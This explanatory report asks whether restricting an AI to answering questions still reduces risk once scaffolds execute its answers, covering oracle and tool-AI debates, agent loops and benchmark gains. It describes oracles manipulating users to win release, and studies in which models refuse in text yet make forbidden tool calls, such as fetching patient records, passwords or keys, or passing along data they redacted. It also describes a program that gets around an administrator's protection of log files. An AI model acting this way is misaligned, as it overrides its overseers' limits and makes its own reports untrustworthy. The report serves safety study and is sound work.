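# Does restricting an AI to answering questions still reduce risk when programs act on the answers?

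## What an answer-only AI is and why it was thought safer

An answer-only AI produces only answers to questions, and people decide what to do with them. The older literature calls such a system an oracle. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

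Researchers who studied answer-only AI were worried about machines more capable than people. Such a system would have great power over the future, its goals might be flawed, and finding a way to control it had proved considerably harder than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions doesn't change its goals, but it removes most of its means of pursuing them. In 2012, the researchers concluded that an AI restricted in this way might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

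### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward a second version of the idea in May 2012. He had been reviewing the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on giving a future superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

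Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. Karnofsky argues that the program does not maximise any quantity that could rise if the driver followed its route, so a misleading display would serve no purpose.

He then wrote out the instructions of both kinds of program. They share step 1, which is to calculate the action A that would score highest on some parameter P, given a data set D. In a tool, step 2 is to show the user a readable summary: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, which other actions also score well. In an agent, step 2 is to execute A. A fuller sketch of the tool appears in an exchange of emails from the year before, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who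 supported the Institute. In outline, and with the agent's ending added for comparison, it runs like this:

```
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best so far:
        best = action

report(best)      # tool
execute(best)     # agent
```

All the intelligence is in the calculation, which comes before the last line of the program, where the action is executed. Karnofsky saw this as good news because programmers can leave out execution wherever they can separate it from calculation, and he believed that most or all modern software allows this. The drawback is that anyone who can leave out the execution step can also add it.

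In the emails, Karnofsky still thought of this program as a form of oracle. In the 2012 post, he distinguished tools, which have no wants, from the oracles he had seen discussed, which were mostly hostile agents in a box whose owners hoped to coerce them into being useful. Both are answer-only systems in the sense used here.

Neither text was written with language models in mind, but a language model fits the definition closely. It takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete, so the system outputs only text.

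The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that writes its prompts, reads its output and determines what, if anything, happens next. The output may include a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as a payment function, an account number and an amount. The part of the scaffold that runs the function is called the executor. A pipeline is a chain of programs in which one passes the model's answer to the next, which uses it automatically. The "tool" in a tool call is the function, whereas Karnofsky's "tool AI" is software that only shows its results to a user.

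### Five protections

The case for answer-only AI combines at least five reasons to expect less harm. The older texts rely on one or more of these reasons without separating them, so the division into five is this report's own.

An answer-only AI cannot move money or run machinery itself, because only answers leave the system. The 2012 definition of an oracle consists solely of this protection. Tallinn pointed out early that calculating an answer can also have side effects. His extreme case was a system that converts the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. The protection therefore has to cover the calculation as well as the answer, and it holds only if the system is prevented from acquiring extra resources while it works.

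**Human review.** A person reads each answer and decides whether to act on it. Karnofsky's argument depends most on this step, because the point of displaying a route is to let the driver reject it. For data collection specifically, he suggested that developers might let the AI skip particular review steps once experience in that domain had shown that those steps worked as intended.

An answer-only AI treats each question separately, carrying no memory or aim from one to the next. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this crucial for one of its two designs, because a system rewarded over many questions could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. In the paper's example, designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each brings the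 danger back, because two halves that are safe separately may not be safe when combined. Splitting the answer works only if the designers can check and reward the first half, and shut that oracle down, before they start the second.

The system can choose only from a short list of answers, in the narrowest case just "yes" or "no". This restriction is the core of the low-bandwidth oracle design. Its designers either write the list by hand or estimate how long a message must be to do serious harm and allow only shorter ones.

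**No reward for effects.** Training rewards accuracy, never what an answer brings about. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, gets there with a lottery. Now and then, with some small probability, an "erasure" takes place: nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the prediction against it. In every other case the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

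R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. An answer that people read earns nothing whatever they do with it, so swaying them cannot pay. The best strategy is to report the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. That is also the price of the design, since its users learn about a world in which they never received the prediction.

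Comparing the three designs shows how far these protections come apart in practice.

| | Karnofsky's tool AI | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, the main safeguard | Safety does not rest on it | Safety does not rest on it |
| Separate questions | Yes: fixed data, no standing aim | Yes, essential | Yes: shutdown after each answer |
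| Narrow answers | No: a full, readable summary | Yes, the main safeguard | No limit on length |
| No reward for effects | By assumption: it has no aims | No | Yes, the main safeguard |

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth examples, the oracle picks, from a list of companies, the stock that will do best over the coming week. People act on the pick, and the reward depends on how the stock did that week. Although the answer is very narrow, it can still affect the reward by influencing investors. Neither of their designs relies on human review, because they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible output would get it released.

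### Objections that need no automation

The oldest objection to oracles is that a capable enough system, even in a perfect box, might use its answers to flatter, bribe or blackmail its way to more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a minimal model in which the oracle picks one output from a set, one of these outputs leads to its release, and release carries the highest possible reward. A reward-maximising system then picks that output every time. Their only evidence about people came from informal role-playing games, in which a player acting as the oracle tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out and succeeded surprisingly often. The games are some evidence of human gullibility but very little evidence about any actual machine. A milder form of the objection doesn't require the oracle to scheme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an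 oracle's answers still affect the world because users base decisions on them.

Karnofsky's tool has no goal of being released, so critics looked for other weaknesses. In his 2012 post *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong focused on how the tool would summarise its plans for people. If a superintelligent tool were asked how to prevent human suffering, its top-ranked plan would be a series of technical steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory or emailing a politician. Nothing in those steps would state that the plan would kill everyone, even if it would. The reader would have to rely on the program's description of where the steps lead, and a badly chosen standard for descriptions could cause a lethal plan to be ranked first and presented as a cure. People could not choose the standard by comparing sample summaries, because they would not know what the samples were summarising.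 Armstrong thought people could do no more than spot checks, and concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

Armstrong did allow that a tool has one advantage over an agent, because people carrying out its plan can stop partway through. An agent could simply start on a plan to kill people one after another. People following the same plan by hand would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail, and a tool that ranks plans by their success would not list it. This safeguard exists because humans carry out the plan, and it is separate from their reading the answer beforehand. Armstrong concluded that the plans the tool does list will be the ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

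The Singularity Institute's best-known answer to Karnofsky is *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), one of its co-founders. Yudkowsky argues that tool AI sounds safe because it is described in one short sentence, as something that shows plans to people. A programmer has to replace that sentence with a rule for choosing what to show. One possible rule is to model the user and the world, then select the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts. A program that follows this rule chooses its outputs by their effect on the user's mind.

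He borrowed a commenter's example of what might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. Scoring the program on outcomes instead of accuracy creates a different problem, because a false statement may lead the patient to the outcome that the program counts as good. Asking for plans that people can understand helps less than one would hope. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of variations, and no human can verify unaided that a DNA sequence will produce the protein the program predicts. He called the instruction "Just make suggestions" "just more English" because it does not specify how the program should choose its answers.

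This shows that the slogan is not a specification, but it doesn't show that a specification is impossible. Yudkowsky did not call any particular failure certain. He predicted that if someone attempted a specification and clarified its vague parts enough, he could show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He offered this as a challenge, based on his experience with other designers, and gave no general proof. The counterfactual oracle, published five years later, is specified down to the reward formula. This precision limits it to a small range of questions, because an automatic system must be able to score every answer against the real outcome.

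Much of the 2012 dispute depends on what step 1 measures. If it scores what would happen if somebody carried out A in full, a seductive description adds nothing to the score, and the remaining risks are honest mistakes and readers who cannot follow the summary. If it scores what will happen once A appears on the screen, anything in the display that sways the reader can affect the score. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, noticed that the prediction function could start from people implementing the action or from the program outputting it, and that calling the program a tool does not settle which. Karnofsky's wording fits scoring the action, while the worst of his critics' cases need a program that scores the display. Programmers choose between the two when they write the function by hand, but nobody writes that function for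 a model that gets its behaviour from training, and what the model comes to favour depends on what the training rewarded.

The exchange did not settle what human review adds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what exactly people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. He also doubted that software would naturally ask first. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort or adds too little. This is an early form of the argument that competition removes the human. Karnofsky (2016) withdrew part of his case in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for their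 lack of concern, and that the tool-agent distinction was probably one of them, but he changed his mind after getting to know the field. He gave up a belief about experts in that post, but did not conclude that tools are no safer than agents.

### Training, output and deployment

"Answer-only" can mean any of three restrictions on a system, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

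A training restriction limits what developers score the model for. In the strictest form, consequence-invariant training, the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence its score or its selection. An output restriction limits what the model may emit, for example to text only, a number, or an item from a list. A deployment restriction limits what surrounds the model, such as who reads the answers, what carries over between questions and which functions the scaffold can run.

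Each can hold without the others. The stock-picking oracle has a tight output restriction but almost no training restriction. An ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to read, but developers usually train such models partly on human ratings. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) counts this as rewarding outputs for their effects on the raters. Scientist AI, the predictor the paper proposes, is the reverse case. Its training is consequence-invariant, but the paper states that the guarantees do not rule out its use inside an agentic system.

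Three of the five protections each depend on one kind of restriction. Not rewarding the AI for the effects of its answers restricts training, keeping answers narrow restricts output, and having humans review answers restricts deployment. The other two protections each need two restrictions. Keeping questions separate requires a reward that ends with each question and a deployment that carries nothing over to the next. Preventing direct effects requires that the model emit only answers and that nothing on the receiving end run them.

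Running a tool without a person does not by itself make it an agent. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book about machine intelligence, places AI systems on two separate scales, one for how far a system acts on preferences and one for how much say humans keep in what it does. This allows for what Grace calls autonomous tools, which run unattended without pursuing any goals. Her example is a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books about them. She thought such tools were plausible only for the limited range of tasks where a designer can supply nearly all the direction in advance.

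In 2011 Tallinn wrote to Karnofsky that the risk from an oracle depends heavily on how it is deployed, even if it only predicts and has no drive to do anything else. In his example, somebody connects the oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere. The program repeatedly asks the oracle for the best data packets to send over the internet, and sends them. The oracle's training and output are unchanged, but the combination is a powerful optimiser. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless somebody hooks the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When pressed, he allowed that such a loop would probably be trivial to add, but he was more afraid of a greedy or malicious user than of a runaway loop. Tallinn was right about how easy and tempting the connection would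 be, as developers now routinely connect language models to programs that act on their output.

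## How a program turns answers into actions

Connecting a model to a program that acts on its output takes very little code. Suppose a company keeps its orders in a database on a server, and a monitoring program raises an alert when something goes wrong there. One night the alert reports that the disk is 97% full. At 100% the database will stop taking orders. A scaffold picks up the alert and handles it like this:

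```
record = alert_text
while alert_is_on():
    question = record + "Which command would fix this?"
    answer   = model(question)
    command  = parse(answer)
    if command is None:
        break
    record = record + command
    record = record + execute(command)     # or: display(command)
```

The scaffold puts the text of the alert in front of a fixed question and sends both to the model. The model returns text, perhaps two sentences about what is filling the disk, then a command that deletes log files older than 30 days. A parser, which is a few lines of ordinary code, finds the command by its agreed format and discards the rest. The executor passes the command to the operating system, as if an administrator had typed it, and returns whatever the system prints. The scaffold adds the command and its output to its record. If the alert is still on, the next question includes both, and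 the model can propose something else.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built an early version of this loop. They did not change the model's weights, but put a few worked examples in its prompt. In their question-answering tests, the model could write actions to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Between actions it wrote "thoughts", such as a plan for the next search. Thoughts and actions are both text from the same model. An action has an effect only because the scaffold runs it, while a thought is just copied into the next prompt.

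### From display to execute

When the last line uses `display`, the command appears on an engineer's screen, and the function returns whatever the engineer types back. The system only answers questions, and a person receives the answers. Replacing `display` with `execute` doesn't change the model's weights, the first question or the first answer.

The change removes two of the five protections outright. The system now has direct effects, because text from the model deletes files. There is also no human review, because the command runs before anyone reads it.

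Using `execute` also removes most of the separation between questions, though less obviously. The record links each question to the next in both versions, but with `display`, everything that reaches the next question passes through the engineer, who can leave out a failed attempt, start afresh or give up. With `execute`, the answer changes the server, the server's response goes into the next question, and the loop continues until the alert stops, so an early mistake can mislead the model at every later step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this kind of feedback as the way to convert its question-answering design into an agent, and the design avoids it for that reason. A programmer could restore the separation by having the scaffold run each command without adding anything to the record. The model would then see the same alert every time and would probably propose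 the same command, even if that command had just failed.

Keeping an AI's answers narrow protects much less when a program acts on them. The parser shortens the answer to just the command, but a one-line command can erase a disk. A length limit makes it harder to persuade a human reader, but here no person reads the answer. A short list of permitted commands would protect the server better.

Only the fifth protection, no reward for effects, remains fully in place. If developers never rewarded the model for the effects of its answers, running the program doesn't change that, because the program's last line plays no part in training. Developers would remove this protection if they later used the records to train the model on which commands cleared the alert.

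How much the change matters depends on the command. *From Recommender to Actor*, a philosophy paper, examines when a model's output stops being advice and becomes an act. Its author summarizes the test in *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a post on a research forum run by Springer Nature. The test has four conditions: the system can change something outside itself, it chooses the means, the consequences would be hard to undo, and they matter for people, rights or institutions. A command that lists the largest files on the disk changes nothing, but the program above runs it in the same way as one that deletes a customer's orders, which meets all four conditions.

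### Prediction plus selection

The model in the server example at least names a command. A model that never names an action, and only predicts, can do the same job if the program makes the choice:

```
for each command in possible_commands:
    chance[command] = predict("the alert clears", record, command)
execute(the command with the highest chance)
```

Each answer here is a single number, about as narrow as an answer can be, and it may be honest. But the program as a whole still takes whichever action is most likely to switch off the alert.

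The general theory of such a combination is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, builds it in two stages. The first is a pure predictor that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It weights every computer program that could have produced the data so far by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Its predictions quickly approach the true probabilities for any sequence whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Hutter calls this setting passive because the prediction doesn't change what happens next, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. But a doctor's choice of treatment may kill the patient, so a theory of such choices has to cover the effects of actions.

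AIXI therefore lets the programs take actions as input, and adds a rule for choosing among the actions:

```
a_k = argmax    Σ    ... max    Σ    (r_k + ... + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))
       a_k   o_k,r_k     a_m o_m,r_m                     q
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the predictor, which covers every program q that, given the actions, would produce exactly the observations o and rewards r under consideration. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to the final step m. Each remaining Σ averages over the observations and rewards the agent might receive, and each max picks the action with the best average. *The New AI* likewise describes AIXI as Solomonoff's prediction scheme combined with this alternation of averaging and maximising. The preference for high rewards comes entirely from the bracket and the max, not from the predictor.

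No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its predictor has to consider every possible program. AIXI shows that prediction and selection are enough in principle to make an agent, but a language model in a loop may still be a poor one.

A program can also build the selection into its question. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-type network on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each step of a recording listed the total reward still to come, the situation and the action taken, and the network learned to predict the action. To use the network, a program enters a high target score, and the network predicts the action that would come before such a score. The program executes the action, subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and repeats.

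In the simplest demonstration, the task was to find the shortest path through a network of points, and the training data contained only random walks. When the program set the target score as high as possible, the predicted steps formed optimal paths. In harder tests, the researchers compared the system with the same kind of model trained to imitate the recordings without seeing scores. On the video game Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score, the system scored 268 and the imitator 139. With a simulated hopping robot and recordings of mixed quality, the system scored 83 and the imitator 28, on a scale where 100 is expert level. The gap almost disappeared when all the recordings came from one mediocre player. Setting a high target mainly picks out the better behaviour in the data, so it adds little when no recorded behaviour is much better than the rest.

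Asking "Which command would fix this?" works like the high target score. It directs the model to the kind of command that people write just before a problem goes away. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same point about a language model trained only to predict human text. If a scaffold states a goal in the input at every turn, the output will be roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

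### Where the agency lies

Researchers disagree about whether such a loop turns the model into an agent or leaves it a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. By this standard, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is not if its training rewards only accuracy. The paper argues that removing any one of the three conditions would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

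Critics reply that the distinction depends on how people use the output. A developer could train a classifier to grade chess moves from excellent to terrible, then write another program that always plays the move with the best grade. Together the two programs play chess, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly classes a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent environment as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over its surroundings than other agents have. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether any system counts as an agent depends on choices such as where the observer draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

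Defenders of non-agentic AI reply that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs for their results. If people change how they respond, the agent changes its outputs to get the same result. An answerer that aims only at the truth doesn't do this, because the true answer to a factual question is usually the same whatever people do with it. Bengio and colleagues build this into their definition of an honest predictor, whose outputs depend on its starting assumptions, type of model and data, and not on any preference about the effects of an answer.

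*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. This definition offers a way to test both positions. In the server example, it classifies the predictor differently from the whole program.

If a programmer reversed the selection rule so that the program ran the command with the lowest predicted chance of success, an honest predictor would still return the same numbers, because each command would be as likely to work as before. A predictor that was trying to get the alert cleared would instead give the best command the lowest number, so that the program would run it. The honest predictor does not adapt its answers to the rule, so it is not an agent by this definition.

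Suppose the whole program is running with its normal selection rule, and an administrator has protected the log files against deletion, perhaps because an auditor needs them. The delete command fails, and "permission denied" goes into the record. On the next pass, the predictor correctly gives that command a lower chance of success. The program then chooses a different command, which may be one that removes the protection and deletes the files. The program counts as an agent because it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. If it does delete the files, it has also bypassed the administrator's restriction, even though every answer the predictor gave was true.

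The defenders are therefore right about the predictor, but the company switches on a larger system, and the critics are right about that. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it cannot be an objective property. That is a fair complaint about the definition, but it matters little for the company, which has to check the whole program because the whole program does the damage.

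Keeping the model non-agentic still has a practical benefit. The server program's goal is in its `while` line and selection rule, where an engineer can read it and stop the program from pursuing it by editing the code. If training had put the goal into the model's weights, it would be harder to find, and nobody could be sure of having removed it. The design that Bengio and colleagues propose relies on this difference. As *AI Safety* (2026) describes it, an external scaffold receives the goal, plans, and proposes actions such as installing a software patch, while the predictor only estimates what would follow. But Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not extend to such scaffolds, and they leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact.

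The defence is weaker for the question in the original program, "Which command would fix this?", because it may have dozens of correct answers. These include deleting old logs, enlarging the disk and, on a loose reading of "fix", turning off the monitoring program. Requiring a true answer rules out commands that would fail, but something else in the model determines which of the remaining commands it gives. By contrast, "How likely is this command to clear the alert?" has one correct answer for a given body of evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a single correct probability for each query because freedom to choose among equally valid answers could let a hidden goal influence the world. It also warns that asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even if training involved no reward. Asking for probabilities avoids some of this,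 but the program then needs a way to generate candidate commands and a separate prediction for each one.

The defence also applies to few of the models that companies now use in such loops. Most have had some training on human ratings, which typically makes a model goal-directed, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The program then has the goal written in its code and possibly others in the model's weights.

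### How much a scaffold adds

Developers have more reason to give up answer-only systems if running a model in a loop makes it much more capable, and some early gains were very large. In 2023, a scaffold called Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's success rate from about 7% to 74% in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The scaffold had the model propose several partial solutions and rate them, then continued from the best ones. It used only prediction and selection, with no outside tools. Other gains were uneven. Yao and colleagues found that, compared with reasoning alone, access to Wikipedia raised accuracy at checking facts from 56% to 61%. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, it lowered accuracy from 29% to 27%, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same steps.

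Most of the recent figures come from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has solved each one. Researchers keep the model the same and change the scaffold, which many call a harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects older results of this kind. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites some of the largest gaps between scaffolds for models from 2025, taken from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

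| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| GPT-5 Medium | 12% | 46% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | Liu and Han |

The rows come from different sets of tasks and scaffolds, so only the gap within each row is informative. The gaps are far smaller in the newest results, and stronger models are only part of the explanation. Liu and Han note that most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold once, although ten identical runs of one system can differ by up to 6 points. Some scaffolds were also poorly connected to the test. In one earlier study, the same scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection and 73% with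 a full one. However, chance does not explain all of the differences between scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the public SWE-bench leaderboard and found a typical gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffold for one model, compared with 5.4 points between repeat entries of the same combination.

In Liu and Han's own tests, no scaffold was best for every model. Switching scaffolds changed the result on about 13% of the hardest tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Some pairings of model and scaffold still showed large differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one other scaffold on the hardest tasks. Token use often varied more than success rates. *SWE-Bench Pro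 V2* (2026) found that the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

None of these studies compares a scaffold with no scaffold, so small gaps between scaffolds do not mean that scaffolds add little. The simplest of the three that Liu and Han tested, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands and never shortens the record. It is close to the nine-line program at the start of this section, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the tasks with it. So with a strong model, a basic loop does nearly as well as an elaborate product. Without a loop, the model would have to write its repair without opening the project's files or running a test. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that better access to tools through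 scaffolds consistently improved models' performance on its cyber tests.

A mathematical result also gives reason to expect gains. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a loop in which a model can hand part of a problem to a fresh copy of itself and receive only the answer. They proved that if S is the most text a model can attend to at once, and S is at least the length of the problem, such loops can solve any problem that takes a computer up to about 2^S steps. Without the loop, the model would need room for exponentially more text. The theorem assumes suitably built models and unlimited time, and the number of nested calls may itself be exponential. Still, it shows that a program can use many answers to solve problems that the model could not solve in one.

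Developers who test just single answers from an answer-only model before release will underestimate what it can do in use, because anyone who can send it questions can add the loop in an afternoon. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold, the program that runs the loop, can alter which tasks a model solves and how it ranks against other models, even when the overall score does not rise. It recommends testing each model in several scaffolds.

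The program around a model, called a scaffold, can also affect how well the model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct in each of five scaffolds. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 94% of the cases correctly in a scaffold that included a reviewer, but only 82% when it had to find the bank's policy by searching. That gap was statistically significant. Another model did about equally well in all five scaffolds, but the evidence that the effect differs between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

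## Whether safe answers mean safe actions

A developer who replaces `display` with `execute` may hope that the model's training will make up for the lost protections. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check whether the models refuse. If a model that refuses in conversation also refused when a program would run its output, removing human review would be less risky, and a test of the model's answers would be a fair test of its actions.

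Swapping that one line doesn't change the model's first question, but developers usually change the question too. They add descriptions of the functions that the scaffold can run, so that the model can write a tool call. The model can then respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a tool call, or both.

Researchers saw early on that a model could behave differently as an agent than in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, recount an experiment in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. More recent studies compare the two settings request by request.

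### Requests refused in chat

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat prompt, a prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools that also pressured the model to comply. The harmful prompts form 384 matched triples. The tools included functions for placing a trade, retrieving a patient's record and changing a student's grade. The researchers checked the tool calls each model wrote but did not run them.

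Twenty fixed rules, one for each tool, determined whether a call was unsafe. One rule flagged any call that requested protected health information, and another flagged any call that left out a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms explain little of the result.

The main measure is called conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = U / R

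R is the number of harmful requests the model refused in chat, and U is the number of those requests for which it made an unsafe call when given tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The measure leaves out requests the model did not refuse in chat, so a low refusal rate there cannot by itself raise or lower the score.

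| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since the model with the lowest divergence has 7 billion parameters and the one with the highest has 14 billion. Pressure in the prompt increased divergence in only two of the five models, and most of the divergence was present without it.

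Command-R's low score may be due more to how rarely it uses tools than to how well it chooses when to use them. It made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Developers can narrow the gap by adding explicit safety reminders to the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions to the model. These reminders lowered divergence in all five models. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

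### Refusing and acting in the same reply

Conditioned divergence compares separate runs, so it could reflect a model refusing in one run and complying in another. Gupta and colleagues also found single replies in which the model refused in text but still made the tool call. In one test, a user asked Gemma for a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this because it would violate the patient's privacy, but in the same turn it called the record tool with a placeholder patient number and asked for the protected health information. In another test, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not carry it out, but the log contains the actual call.

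A person reading these replies would see a refusal, but a scaffold's parser still extracts the call and the executor runs it, so the refusal has no effect.

Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often models refuse a request in words but still make the forbidden call. They tested six of the strongest models available in early 2026 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2) in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and collected 17,420 usable results. Most of the harmful prompts used known manipulation techniques, while others just made the request. Even when the system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorised, this happened in 219 cases, about 5% of the harmful runs with that system prompt. Every model did it at least once.

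The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is a more useful figure for anyone who relies on written refusals. It was lowest for Claude with the safety instructions, at 1.0%, and highest for GPT-5.2 with instructions that encouraged tool use, at 79.3% (211 of 266 refusals). Claude's share with those same instructions was 7.2%.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The researchers scored refusals on the model's final message, after all its calls had finished, so a model may have fetched private data and then declined to pass it on, which is better than handing it over. But when a call sends a payment or deletes a file, a later refusal doesn't undo it. The tools were also mock-ups that returned data to anyone, without logins or permissions, so the results show what the models attempted rather than what would have happened in a real company.

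The ranking of the models should be read with caution for the same reason as Command-R's score. With ordinary instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no calls at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

In the records, GPT-5.2 sometimes blacked out personal data in its text while passing the full data to a tool. In most of Claude's failures, according to a rough keyword classification, Claude recognised the risk in its written reasoning before it made the tool call. In one run, it identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to go along with it. It then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the system's access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls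 blocked the calls, but a pipeline without them would have handed over the passwords and keys.

Models also refuse in writing while making the requested call when nobody has tried to manipulate them. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models plain harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. Of the calls the models made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from none for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo. Fetching a page does no damage in itself, so the researchers also judged the responses that followed a call, and found that on average 74.5% were harmful.

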